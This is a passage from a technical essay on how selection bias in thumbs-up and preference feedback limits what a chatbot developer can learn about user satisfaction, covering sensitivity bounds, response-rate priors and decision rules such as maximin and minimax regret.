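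They started from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses from 1 to 10. They counted a score of 7 or more as satisfactory, and 62.5 per cent of responses met this threshold. They grouped the prompts by topic and dropped those that fitted no topic, which left 18 topics and about 10,000 responses. Then they hid the scores and simulated users giving a thumbs up or thumbs down. In each topic, satisfied users gave feedback at a rate between 2 and 12 per cent. To make dissatisfied users give feedback more often, the researchers multiplied this rate by a factor drawn at random for each topic, between 1 and a maximum that they varied.

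Reweighting by topic assumes that, within a topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond. The table compares its error with that of the plain share of thumbs-up. The last column shows the error of a model that also uses prior information about response rates. All errors are in percentage points.

| Largest response factor for dissatisfied users | Plain share of thumbs-up | Reweighted by topic | With priors on response rates |
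|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

(The paper's abstract gives the plain error as 25 to 43 points, but its detailed results start at 2.5.)

In the first row, selection is ignorable within topics, and reweighting is almost exact. In the other rows, that assumption fails, and reweighting removes only about a quarter to a third of the error. The method's 95 per cent interval doesn't reveal the error that remains. With a factor of up to 10, the interval ran from 33 to 40 per cent, while the true value was 62.5 per cent. When Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the simulation 50 times, the interval never contained the true value.

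More flexible models didn't solve the problem on their own. At the same setting, all the models without informative priors on response rates, including topic reweighting, missed by 22 to 33 points. One overestimated quality and the rest underestimated it.

### Why the prior supplies the answer

Let Q be the true share of satisfied users in a topic, and let r₊ and r₋ be the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. The company observes two numbers:

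thumbs-up per conversation = Q · r₊

thumbs-down per conversation = (1 − Q) · r₋

There are two equations and three unknowns. In the simulation with a factor of up to 10, there were about 4.4 thumbs-up and 12.3 thumbs-down per 100 conversations. Treating all topics as one for simplicity, each row below would produce exactly those counts:

| True share satisfied | Response rate if satisfied | Response rate if dissatisfied |
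|---|---|---|
| 26% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 8.7% | 24.7% |
| 62.5% | 7.0% | 32.9% |
| 80% | 5.5% | 61.7% |

The only limit is that response rates can't exceed 100 per cent, so Q can be anywhere from 4.4 to 87.7 per cent. This is the same interval as the bound without assumptions, pq to pq + (1 − p). If we assume ignorable selection, the two response rates must be equal, which gives the first row.

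Morandi and Viswanathan instead assume that satisfied users respond about 7 per cent of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond, with some leeway around both figures. With the counts above, a rate of 7 per cent implies that 62 per cent of users are satisfied, and a factor of 2.5 implies 47 per cent. The full model's estimate, 55 per cent, falls between the two. Its intervals contained the true value in all 50 repetitions, but they were typically 40 percentage points wide.

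The prior on response rates was accurate, since 7 per cent is exactly the average rate the simulation used for satisfied users. Assuming a rate of 5 per cent would have implied that 87 per cent of users were satisfied, while assuming 10 per cent would have implied that only 44 per cent were. The prior treats both response rates as quite likely. In the first row of the earlier table, where dissatisfied users were no more likely to respond than satisfied ones, the model with informative priors did worst of the three because it corrected for a bias that didn't exist.

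We can't tell which assumption is right from how well a model predicts the feedback. The model with informative priors and the one that reweights by topic predicted the thumbs ratings about equally well, but their estimates of quality differed by 18 points.

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a company can set the priors from its own records without knowing the quality of its answers. The company would set r₊ to twice the rate of thumbs-up, and the factor for dissatisfied users to the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up. This rule assumes that about half of users are satisfied, and they argue that the priors are wide enough to absorb the error. But substituting these values into the two equations always gives Q = 50 per cent, whatever the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. If the company sets the priors once and keeps them fixed, later changes in these rates may show whether quality is rising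 or falling, as long as people's habits of responding stay the same. To learn the level of quality, the company needs outside evidence about how often satisfied and dissatisfied people respond. Evidence that supports only a range of response rates will give only a range for quality.

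## How far do weaker assumptions about selection narrow the bounds?

Assuming ignorable selection narrows the bounds on θ to a single number, while with no assumption about selection they cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100 per cent. A company can instead make an intermediate assumption, that unrecorded differences between people affect who gives feedback, but only up to a limit.

### A limit on unexplained selection

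Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, call their version of this assumption conditional Γ-biased sampling. Recorded traits may affect a person's chance of being in the annotator pool by any amount. Among people with the same recorded traits x, the chance for those with preference y can differ from the group's average only by a factor between 1/Γ and Γ:

1/Γ ≤ P(S = 1 | x, y) / P(S = 1 | x) ≤ Γ

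With Γ = 1, selection is ignorable. With Γ = 1.5, people who prefer *a* and people who prefer *b* may each be between two-thirds and 1.5 times as likely to give feedback as the average person with their traits. Some users can have no chance of giving feedback under this assumption, as long as they don't make up nearly everyone who holds a particular preference.

The bounds on θ follow from Bayes' rule. The share of raters who prefer *a* equals the share of users who do, multiplied by the ratio above. So θ must lie between q/Γ and Γq. The same argument for *b* puts 1 − θ between (1 − q)/Γ and Γ(1 − q). Both conditions have to hold, which gives

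max(q/Γ, 1 − Γ(1 − q)) ≤ θ ≤ min(Γq, 1 − (1 − q)/Γ)

For q = 0.70 and Γ = 1.5, the condition on *a* alone allows any θ above 0.47, and the condition on *b* narrows the range to 0.55 to 0.80. At a low response rate these bounds are sharp, since any θ between them gives selection ratios, q/θ and (1 − q)/(1 − θ), that are both within the limits.

| Γ | Share of users who prefer *a*, if 70% of raters do | Agreement among raters needed to establish a majority |
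|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | More than 50% |
| 1.1 | 67–73% | More than 55% |
| 1.5 | 55–80% | More than 67% |
| 2 | 40–85% | More than 75% |
| 3.5 | 20–91% | More than 86% |
| 15.5 | 5–98% | More than 97% |
| 50 | 1.4–99.4% | More than 99% |

The majority for *a* is no longer certain once 1 − Γ(1 − q) falls to one half, which happens at

Γ = 1/(2(1 − q))

This is 1.67 when 70 per cent of raters prefer *a*, and 1.11 when 55 per cent do. An evenly split population could produce the 70 per cent majority if people who prefer *a* responded at 140 per cent of the average rate and people who prefer *b* at 60 per cent, a ratio of 2.3. A ratio of 1.2 is enough to produce the 55 per cent majority.

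The last row of the table repeats the bound without assumptions for a response rate of 2 per cent, because if the average chance of responding is p, nobody's chance can be more than 1/p times the average without exceeding one. Each answer's share among users is therefore at least p times its share among raters, so θ ≥ pq and 1 − θ ≥ p(1 − q), which is the earlier bound. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) derives the bound this way for ratings on any scale. When most people respond, however, setting Γ to 1/p is a real assumption, because it also rules out very low chances of responding. If 60 per cent of users respond and 90 per cent of them prefer *a*, the bound without assumptions is 54 to 94 per cent, while Γ = 1.67 gives 83 to 94 per cent.

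### Reweighting first

A company that has recorded users' traits can calculate these bounds for each group and average them, weighting each group by its share of users. In the earlier example, 30 per cent of users were experts, and 80 per cent of experts and 40 per cent of novices preferred *a*. At Γ = 1.5, the share who prefer *a* is between 70 and 87 per cent among experts and between 27 and 60 per cent among novices. The weighted average is between 40 and 68 per cent for all users.

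The reweighted estimate was 52 per cent, and a Γ of only 1.06 is enough to undo that majority. For the raw share of 72 per cent, the formula gives 1.79, so a company that skipped the reweighting would have thought its result far more secure than it was.

Sahoo and colleagues argue for limiting only the selection that recorded traits don't explain. The shortage of novices alone would require a single limit on all selection to be at least 3.5 here, and the bounds would then run from 21 to 92 per cent.

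### Outcomes on a scale

Similar bounds exist for average welfare when the company has scores instead of choices. To find the lowest average consistent with Γ, we give the worst-off raters as much weight as the limit allows, which is Γ, and everyone else as little as possible, which is 1/Γ. The weights must average 1, so the heavily weighted group has to be a fraction 1/(Γ + 1) of the raters. This gives

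lowest average = (1/Γ) × (raters' mean) + (1 − 1/Γ) × (mean of the lowest 1/(Γ + 1) of raters)

The highest average uses the best-off raters in the same way. In finance, the mean of a distribution's tail is called conditional value-at-risk.

Suppose raters' welfare averages 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the worst-off 40 per cent of raters average 0.6 and the best-off 40 per cent average 0.95. At Γ = 1.5, the average for all users is between 0.73 and 0.85. With no assumptions about selection and a response rate of 2 per cent, the bounds were 0.016 and 0.996.

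Much of this gain comes from assuming that raters have had every kind of experience that users have. Under the model, if one rater in a thousand was seriously harmed, at most Γ users in a thousand were. If no rater was harmed, the upper bound is zero, however large Γ is. The formula would therefore miss the most important outcome if the people who were harmed never came back to rate anything.

### Annotators who are not users

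Paid annotators who never use the chatbot weren't selected from its users, so a ratio of selection probabilities has no meaning for them. Asiaee, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift*, avoid this problem by directly comparing two populations, the participants in a medical trial and the patients who will later get the treatment. They assume that, among people with the same recorded traits and the same treatment, any outcome is at most Λ times as common in one population as in the other. The mathematics is the same as for Γ, so the formula for the choice share also applies to paid annotators, with Λ in place of Γ.

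They prove that the extreme cases always have the form described above, with weights of Λ on one side of a threshold and 1/Λ on the other. If a lower outcome had more than its minimum weight while a higher one had less than its maximum, moving weight from the lower to the higher would raise the average. To calculate the upper bound, a computer only has to sort the outcomes and give each as much weight as allowed, starting with the highest.

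To bound a treatment's effect, Asiaee and colleagues subtract the highest possible average without it from the lowest possible average with it, and the reverse for the other end. They tested the bounds on simulated trials in which an unrecorded trait changed the effect:

| Method | Width of interval | How often it contained the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds with Λ = 1.4 | 1.36 | 98% |
| Bounds with Λ = 2 | 2.76 | 100% |
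| Bounds that assume only a limited range of outcomes | 14.6 | 100% |

The standard estimate assumes no shift. As the trials grew from 200 to 5,000 participants, its confidence intervals narrowed, and the proportion containing the true effect fell from about 50 per cent to under 10 per cent.

These results depend on knowing roughly how large the shift is, which the researchers knew because they had created it. The bounds are also less impressive for yes-or-no outcomes. At Λ = 2 they were 0.98 wide, about half the range of possible effects, which runs from −1 to 1.

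### What value of Γ is plausible?

The ratings can't reveal Γ, because it describes people who gave none. Evidence from elsewhere gives some idea of its size.

In the strongest selection that Morandi and Viswanathan simulated, dissatisfied users respond 30 times as often as satisfied users. If half of users are satisfied, the average response rate is then 15.5 times the rate of satisfied users, so Γ is 15.5. Ratings are almost worthless when selection is that strong. But Morandi and Viswanathan think dissatisfied users are typically 1.5 to 6 times as likely to respond, which corresponds to a Γ between 1.25 and 3.5 if half of users are satisfied.

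They also mention a deployed system in which response rates differed by a factor of more than 28 between types of interaction. A company can record the type of each interaction and correct for this difference by reweighting, so it doesn't imply a large Γ. In the same system, 34 per cent of feedback was positive, while the estimated true quality was 83 per cent. If selection within types explained that whole gap, Γ would be about 3.9.

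The BlenderBot 3 data suggest a smaller value. Replies that crowdworkers judged bad were over-represented among rated replies by a factor of about 1.8.

*Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (Lafférs et al., 2026) estimates how strongly willingness to respond correlates with opinion in an American election survey. The correlation ranges from about zero to about 0.5 depending on the question, and correcting for it makes little difference for most questions. If willingness and opinion are jointly normal and people split evenly on the question, a correlation of 0.5 means a Γ of about 1.8 at a response rate of 35 per cent. At a response rate of 2 per cent, it means a Γ of about 5.8, because only the most willing people respond. Γ values from surveys with higher response rates may therefore be too low for chatbots.

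Some people may find it easier to judge a difference in percentage points than a ratio. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) proposes assuming that the average among people outside the sample differs from the average inside it by at most K. For the fever question, with a response rate of 2 per cent and 70 per cent of raters preferring *a*, we can still conclude that most users prefer *a* as long as K is less than about 20 percentage points. A doctor might have an informed view on whether silent users could differ from raters by that much.

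### Calibrating against recorded traits

Researchers often judge how much an unrecorded trait might affect selection by leaving out a recorded one and calculating how much selection then goes unexplained. In the fever pool, people who prefer *b* make up 28 per cent of raters but, after reweighting by medical training, 48 per cent of users. Without a record of medical training, Γ would be 0.48/0.28, or about 1.7. If an unrecorded trait such as chronic illness mattered as much as medical training, a Γ of 1.7 would be realistic.

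Researchers usually call a conclusion robust if the selection needed to overturn it exceeds this reference value, as in *Assessing Sensitivity to Unconfoundedness* (2020). The reweighted majority of 52 per cent is clearly not robust, since a Γ of 1.06 overturns it.

McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, point out several weaknesses in this practice. The result depends on which trait the researchers leave out, and they often don't justify the choice. Leaving out one trait at a time can be misleading when several traits overlap. For example, dropping age may change little if the company also knows who is retired. The reference value is an estimate, and most studies ignore its sampling error.

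McClean and colleagues instead build the comparison into the model by assuming that unrecorded traits matter at most some number of times as much as recorded ones. This lets them account for sampling error, which can make a conclusion look more or less robust. They warn that researchers can still abuse this multiple by choosing weak traits for the comparison, which makes the selection needed to overturn a finding look large.

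Informal calibration can greatly underestimate the importance of an unrecorded trait, even when a recorded trait is exactly like it. This happened in a simulation in *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024).

Even a better procedure would rely on the assumption that recorded traits are a good guide to unrecorded ones. Companies record what is easy to record, such as country and frequency of use. Whether someone was too ill to leave a rating is harder to record, and it may be much more closely related to which fever answer suits them.

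### Assuming only a direction

A company may have no idea how strong selection is but think it knows which way it runs. Suppose dissatisfied users are at least as likely to give feedback as satisfied ones. If Q is the share of users who are satisfied, and r₊ and r₋ are the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users, the share of feedback that is positive is

Q·r₊ / (Q·r₊ + (1 − Q)·r₋)

If r₋ is at least as large as r₊, the denominator is at least r₊, so the expression is at most Q. The observed share of satisfied users is therefore a lower bound on the true share. Economists call this kind of assumption monotone selection. It does not change the upper bound.

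In Morandi and Viswanathan's simulation with response factors of up to 10, the direction assumption raises the lower bound from 4.4 to 26 per cent, the observed share of positive feedback. If dissatisfied users respond more in every topic, the topic-reweighted figure of about 36 per cent is also a valid lower bound, though it was a poor estimate of the true 62.5 per cent. If the range of 1.5 to 6 is treated as firm limits on the overall response ratio, the bounds are 35 and 68 per cent.

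The direction assumption doesn't always hold. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, studied 8,880 customer-service conversations at a consumer-goods company, of which 537 ended with a rating. A language model read every transcript and estimated how satisfied the customer was. The rated conversations averaged 3.62 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.91 for all conversations. Satisfied customers seem to have been more likely to respond, in which case the observed average would be an upper bound, not a lower one. Hong and Potteiger work for a company whose platform produces such estimates. The estimates correlated at 0.65 with customers' own ratings, so they could be wrong about customers who gave none.

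*From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) reports that both satisfied and dissatisfied users click a feedback button more often than neutral ones. With this kind of selection, the positive share of feedback can be either lower or higher than the share of satisfied users. Suppose only angry and delighted users respond. If 20 per cent of users are angry, 10 per cent are delighted and 70 per cent are mildly content, a third of the feedback is positive, although 80 per cent of users are at least content. If 5 per cent are angry, 20 per cent are delighted and 75 per cent are mildly disappointed, 80 per cent of the feedback is positive, although only 20 per cent of users are satisfied.

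### Using transcripts under a weaker assumption

Chen and colleagues also use a language model's readings of transcripts, without assuming that the readings are accurate. They assume instead that, among equally satisfied people, the reading is unrelated to whether a person responds. They call such a reading a *weak shadow variable*.

An example shows why this helps. Suppose there are 1,000 conversations, and the language model classes 560 as good and 440 as bad. The good ones received 24 thumbs-up and 8 thumbs-down, and the bad ones 6 thumbs-up and 32 thumbs-down. Let each thumbs-up stand for w₊ satisfied users and each thumbs-down for w₋ dissatisfied ones. Under the assumption, these weights are the same in both classes, so

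24w₊ + 8w₋ = 560

6w₊ + 32w₋ = 440

The solution is w₊ = 20 and w₋ = 10. The 30 thumbs-up therefore represent 600 satisfied users, or 60 per cent, although only 43 per cent of the thumbs were positive. The answer is exact even though the model in this example misjudges one conversation in five.

If satisfaction has more levels than the reading, there are too few equations for an exact answer, but the equations still narrow the bounds. In partly simulated experiments based on real customer-service conversations, the bounds narrowed by about 89 per cent. The assumption fails if, among equally dissatisfied people, those who complain openly in the chat are more likely to press the button. Chen and colleagues found in their data that once they knew a customer's actual rating, the readings added little or nothing to predictions of who responds.

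### Why these methods don't carry over to comparisons

A direction assumption about satisfaction doesn't determine which of two responses is over-represented among raters' choices. Someone unhappy with the chatbot might prefer either fever answer. We also can't sensibly assume in general that raters lean towards the first answer, because swapping the labels *a* and *b* would reverse the assumption.

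A more plausible assumption is that people with strong preferences respond more, but this doesn't determine the direction of the bias either. Suppose 60 per cent of users mildly prefer *a*, 40 per cent strongly prefer *b*, and people with strong preferences are twice as likely to respond. Only 43 per cent of raters will then choose *a*. If instead the preference for *a* is strong and the preference for *b* is mild, 75 per cent will. To know the direction of the bias, the company would have to know which side cares more, and it can't learn that from single comparisons.

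Rating the two answers separately doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 60 per cent of the feedback on *a* is positive, compared with 50 per cent for *b*. If dissatisfied users respond more, both figures are lower bounds, and at a low response rate the true figures could be almost anything above them. Satisfaction with *a* could be 40 points lower than satisfaction with *b*, or 50 points higher.

A transcript is also weaker evidence of preference than of satisfaction, because most silent users saw only one answer. Their conversations may show whether they liked that answer, but not whether they would have preferred another.

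A direction assumption is sometimes reasonable. Suppose *b* is the current answer and the only realistic complaint about it is that it sends too many people to the doctor. Users who complain then probably prefer *a*, and if they are also more likely to give feedback, support for *a* among raters is an upper bound on support among all users. This assumption depends on knowledge of these particular answers, so a company would have to argue for it again for each new pair.

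### When a bound is informative

Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski gave the first formal treatment of this question in 1995, according to *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017). They called bounds informative if the bounds excluded any logically possible value, and defined the *breakdown point* as the largest amount of error in the data at which the bounds remain informative. Bounds of 1.4 to 99.4 per cent are informative by that standard, but they are not enough for a developer to choose between two answers, since either could still be the better one.

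For such a choice, the position of the interval matters more than its width. An interval from 55 to 80 per cent establishes that most users prefer *a*, while a much narrower one from 49 to 52 per cent doesn't show which option most users prefer. When no single Γ is credible, the developer can report the value at which the conclusion fails, which Asiaee and colleagues call the tipping point. Readers can then compare that value with what they believe about selection.

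The tipping point depends on what the developer wants to conclude. To show that *a* is better on average, the share of users who prefer it has to pass the higher threshold given earlier, which rises with M, the largest possible difference in utility. This table combines those thresholds with the bounds for Γ:

| Share of raters who prefer *a* | Γ at which the majority is lost | Γ at which the average gain becomes uncertain, M = 4 | The same, M = 8 |
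|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.11 | Uncertain even at Γ = 1 | Uncertain even at Γ = 1 |
| 70% | 1.67 | 1.33 | Uncertain even at Γ = 1 |
| 90% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

Selection as strong as in the BlenderBot data, with a Γ of about 1.8, would be enough to undo a 70 per cent majority for *a*. A 90 per cent majority would survive a Γ of 3.5, the top of the range based on Morandi and Viswanathan's figures. The conclusion that *a* is better on average would also survive that Γ if M is 4, but not if M is 8.

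These comparisons use values of Γ from ratings of single responses. Nobody seems to have measured Γ for choices between two responses. Doing so would require evidence from people who normally don't give feedback, for example through randomised invitations to respond. When the interval includes both possibilities, the developer still has to give users one of the two answers. Lei, Sahoo and Wager (2023), in *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection*, work out the best choice under the same limit on selection, which depends on how pessimistic the developer wants to be.

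## When is a pessimistic policy justified?

A developer who can't tell which answer is better for users still has to choose one, even if that means keeping the current answer. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when the evidence leaves a range of possibilities. The rules differ mainly in how much weight they give to the worst possibilities.

Suppose 10 per cent of users score both fever answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Their scores average 0.8 for answer *a*, which explains how to manage the fever at home, and 0.6 for answer *b*, which advises seeing a doctor that day. The other 90 per cent give no scores, and their average could be anything from 0 to 1 for either answer, so the average for all users lies between 0.08 and 0.98 for *a*, and between 0.06 and 0.96 for *b*. The company also has a cautious answer *c*, which declines to advise and gives the number of a nurse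 helpline. Assume for now that the company knows from other evidence that *c* is worth 0.5 to everyone.

### Four criteria

Decision theorists call each possible truth about the silent users a *state*. Let W(d, s) be the average welfare of all users if the company makes decision d and the state is s.

- *Maximin* picks the decision whose lowest W(d, s) is highest.
- *Max-min gain* starts from a default d₀ and picks the decision whose lowest value of W(d, s) − W(d₀, s) is highest.
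- *Minimax regret* picks the decision with the smallest possible maximum regret. Regret in state s is the shortfall from the best available decision in that state.
- *Bayesian choice* gives each state a probability and picks the decision with the highest expected welfare.

The statistician Abraham Wald concentrated on maximin and Bayesian choice, and Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951, according to *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026).

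Maximin picks *a* over *b*, as the respondents would, because 0.08 is greater than 0.06. It picks *c* over *a* because 0.5 is greater than 0.08.

Minimax regret depends on the difference between *a* and *c*, which lies between −0.42 and 0.48. Giving everyone *a* could be worse than giving everyone *c* by 0.42, and giving everyone *c* could be worse by 0.48, so *a* has the smaller maximum regret. The company can reduce it further by splitting users at random. If a share z of them get *a*, the maximum regret is the larger of 0.42z and 0.48(1 − z). It is lowest, at 0.22, when the two are equal, which happens at z = 0.48/0.90, or about 53 per cent. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, suggests thinking of maximum regret as a compensation bill. If the company had to repay users for every wrong decision, the split would roughly halve the most it could owe.

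The max-min gain rule keeps the default, whichever answer that is. If the default is *c*, switching to *a* could lower welfare by 0.42, while keeping *c* guarantees a gain of zero. If the default is *a*, switching to *c* could lower welfare by 0.48, so the rule again keeps the default.

A Bayesian has to form an expectation about silent users. If the company expects their average welfare from answer *a* to be m, overall expected welfare is 0.08 + 0.9m, which exceeds 0.5 when m is above about 0.47.

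| Criterion | Choice between *a* and *b* | Choice between *a* and *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | *a* | *c* |
| Max-min gain | The default | The default |
| Minimax regret, same answer for everyone | *a* | *a* |
| Minimax regret, users may be split | 51% *a*, 49% *b* | 53% *a*, 47% *c* |
| Bayesian, expecting silent users to average 0.5 for *a* and *b* | *a* | *a* |

### Unequal ignorance

Maximin ranks *a* and *b* in the same order as the respondents do because the company knows equally little about both. The worst case for each answer is that silent users score it 0, which lowers both averages without changing their order. Pessimism changes the choice once *c* is available, because the company is uncertain about *a* and certain about *c*.

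The difference in knowledge doesn't have to be that large. If the respondents' averages stayed the same but only 7 per cent of users had scored *a* and 10 per cent had scored *b*, the worst cases would be 0.056 and 0.06, and maximin would pick *b*. Pessimistic methods in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, similarly favour well-documented options.

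A theorem in *Externally Valid Policy Choice* (Adjaho and Christensen, 2022) describes a case of equal ignorance. It covers policies that assign a treatment according to people's recorded traits, when the target population can differ from the studied one by a Wasserstein distance of up to ε. This distance measures how far people's outcomes have to move to turn one population into the other, and ε is the most by which the average effect of treatment can differ between the two.

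If outcomes can shift but recorded traits can't, the worst-case welfare of every policy is its ordinary welfare minus ε. An adversary trying to do as much damage as possible would lower the treated outcome of everyone the policy treats and the untreated outcome of everyone else, and the total damage would always be ε. The policy that is best in the studied population is therefore also the maximin policy, however large ε is. (When outcomes have a minimum, worst-case welfare can't fall below it, so some policies may tie at the bottom.)

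This changes if the criterion is the gain over treating nobody. The worst-case gain of any policy that treats someone is its ordinary gain minus ε, while treating nobody has a gain of zero in every population. To be better than treating nobody under this criterion, a policy must therefore have an ordinary gain above ε.

The theorem also fails if people's traits can shift. An adversary can then move people who benefit from treatment across the policy's cut-off, so that they go untreated. Adjaho and Christensen apply this to an experiment in which researchers offered business training to 1,096 of 2,009 Kenyan firms run by women. Training raised profits by about 157 shillings on average. The ordinary method would train firms whose earlier weekly profits were between 40 and 3,034 shillings, or 98 per cent of the firms in the experiment. Once ε reaches 1 shilling, the robust policy is to train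 every firm, which leaves no cut-off for the adversary to move firms across. Adjaho and Christensen suggest that an ε of about 50 might be reasonable for a decision made four years after the experiment.

So pessimism can favour more intervention as well as less. It may also guard against the wrong thing, such as arbitrary shifts in the traits of the people an organisation serves. Lei and colleagues point out that the organisation can usually observe those traits, so this protection is often unnecessary.

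### The best policies under a limit on selection

Lei and colleagues derive the best choice under three of these criteria when Γ limits how strongly unrecorded traits affect who responds. Their formulas apply separately to each group of people with the same recorded traits, and assume that everyone in a group gets the same answer. Let τ be the respondents' average gain from *a* over *b*, and let k = 1 − 1/Γ. For each answer, let T be the average of its scores after dropping the lowest 1/(Γ + 1), and let B be the average after dropping the highest 1/(Γ + 1).

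For example, suppose 80 per cent of respondents score *a* at 1 and the rest score it at 0, while everyone scores *b* at 0.75. Then τ is 0.05. With Γ = 1.5, *a* has a T of 1 and a B of 0.67, while *b* has 0.75 for both.

| Criterion | Choose *a* if τ is at least | Threshold in the example | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule, ignoring selection | 0 | 0 | *a* |
| Maximin | k(T_a − T_b) | 0.083 | *b* |
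| Max-min gain, default *b* | k(T_a − B_b) | 0.083 | *b* |
| Max-min gain, default *a* | k(B_a − T_b) | −0.028 | *a* |
| Minimax regret | The average of the two thresholds for max-min gain | 0.028 | *a* |

Each formula compares the answers using bounds on their averages. At Γ = 1.5, the average for *a* lies between 0.70 and 0.87, and the average for *b* is 0.75. Maximin compares the lower bounds, and minimax regret compares the midpoints. Max-min gain switches from the default only if the other answer's lower bound is above the default's upper bound.

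The midpoint for *a* is 0.78, slightly below the respondents' average of 0.80. Most respondents give *a* the highest possible score, so silent users can lower its average by more than they can raise it. If *b* were worth 0.79 to everyone, minimax regret would also pick *b*, although respondents would prefer *a* on average.

Lei and colleagues tested these rules in a simulation. Each person has a recorded trait X, spread evenly from −3 to 3. Treatment raises everyone's outcome by 1.5, but people with a hidden vulnerability also lose 5X if X is positive. In the study population, 20 per cent are vulnerable, so the average effect is positive when X is below 1.5, and the ordinary rule treats everyone in that range. The table gives average outcomes in target populations with different shares of vulnerable people, with Γ = 2 for the robust rules.

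| Share vulnerable in the target population | Ordinary rule | Maximin | Max-min gain over treating nobody | Max-min gain over treating everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.13 |
| 20% | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.83 | −0.36 |
| 90% | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.76 | −1.88 |

Maximin loses 0.06 when the target population is like the study population, and gains 0.47 when 90 per cent of people are vulnerable. This seems a good trade for anyone who takes the second possibility seriously. A Γ of 2 formally allows for populations in which up to 40 per cent are vulnerable, so maximin did well even beyond the range it was designed for. The last column shows a danger of max-min gain. With "treat everybody" as the default, the evidence was never strong enough for the rule to stop treatment, even where treatment did great harm.

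The paper also reports that minimax regret treated more people than the ordinary rule in this simulation. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's own formula, which at Γ = 2 limits treatment to people with X up to about 1.2.

A second experiment used real data from the 2006 primary election in Michigan. Some voters had received a letter warning that their neighbours would learn whether they voted. Lei and colleagues built a study population in which 67 per cent of people had voted in 2004, and a target population in which 18 per cent had. The ordinary rule sent letters to 66 per cent of the target population, and 31 per cent voted. Maximin with a Γ of 1.2 or more sent letters to everyone, and turnout was 34 per cent. Max-min gain with "no letters" as the default sent fewer letters as Γ rose, and none at Γ = 1.5, where turnout was 27 per cent. The most pessimistic-sounding criterion recommended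 the most intervention, and the one that protected the default did worst. (The experiment counted only votes, so it took no account of how people felt about the letters.)

### Splitting users between answers

The 53 per cent split between *a* and *c* is an instance of a rule that Charles Manski derived for missing outcomes. As Manski (2019), in *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*, explains, minimax regret gives everyone the same treatment only if that treatment is better for every possible distribution of the missing data. Otherwise some people get each. If L and U are the lowest and highest possible averages, the share who get *a* rather than *b* is

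(U_a − L_b) / [(U_a − L_a) + (U_b − L_b)]

For *a* and *b* in the fever example, this is 0.92/1.80, or 51 per cent. The respondents clearly prefer *a*, but they are only a tenth of the users, so their preference moves the split just one point from even.

Splitting works because a fixed choice does very badly in one state, while a mixture does moderately badly in several. Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, note that randomising usually helps a decision maker who faces the worst case. This improves the population average, but each patient still gets one answer, which may be wrong for them, and two patients with identical symptoms may get different advice. A chatbot already picks its words partly at random, so a split is technically easy, but a company might find it hard to explain to the patient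 who got the worse answer.

Manski's formula treats the respondents' averages as known. In 2012 the economist Jörg Stoye studied a related problem in which an experiment has both sampling error and limited validity, meaning that its result may not carry over fully to the people affected by the decision. Suppose the estimated gain from *a* has standard error σ, and the true gain for all users can differ from the respondents' by at most K. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, give the solution for a very similar problem. If K is less than about 1.25σ, minimax regret follows the estimate and gives everyone the answer that looks better. If K is larger, the company should randomise, giving *a* with probability

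Φ(estimate / √(2K²/π − σ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Yata (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, extends Stoye's result to many other settings and finds the same pattern: the best rule randomises when the range of possible effects is wide compared with the sampling error.

A company with more ratings has more reason to randomise. If few people have responded, chance already makes the estimate unpredictable, which spreads the risk much as a deliberate split would. With a million ratings the estimate hardly varies, so the company has to randomise deliberately to spread the risk.

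Suppose the estimated gain is 0.10, σ is 0.02 and K is 0.2. Stoye's rule gives *a* to 74 per cent of users. But Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that when K is large enough, infinitely many rules have the same maximum regret. One alternative increases the share linearly from 0 to 100 per cent as the estimate rises from about −K to K, which gives *a* to 75 per cent here. If the estimated gain is instead 0.25, the true gain should lie roughly between 0.05 and 0.45, so *a* is better throughout that range. The linear rule then gives *a* to everyone, but Stoye's rule still gives *b* to 6 per cent of users.

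Minimax regret alone doesn't exclude either rule. Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the straight-line rule because it randomises least often among a broad class of optimal rules. A company that objects to splitting users also has a good reason to prefer it.

Other objectives give different answers. Under a criterion that penalises large regrets more than proportionally, the optimal rule always splits users to some extent, and *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) finds that this remains true under partial identification. If the goal is to maximise the welfare of the median user, or of some other quantile, *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) finds cases in which every rule is optimal, including rules that ignore the data.

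### Reasons for caution

The strongest reason for caution about *a* is that it might do irreversible harm. Suppose the company will learn after one month whether *a* or *c* is better, and cares about users' welfare over ten months. If the harm from *a* ends when the company withdraws it, the loss from wrongly choosing *a* is 0.42 for one month. If the harm lasts, the loss is 0.42 a month for ten months, or 4.2. The loss from wrongly choosing *c* is 0.48, because the company can switch to *a* in the second month.

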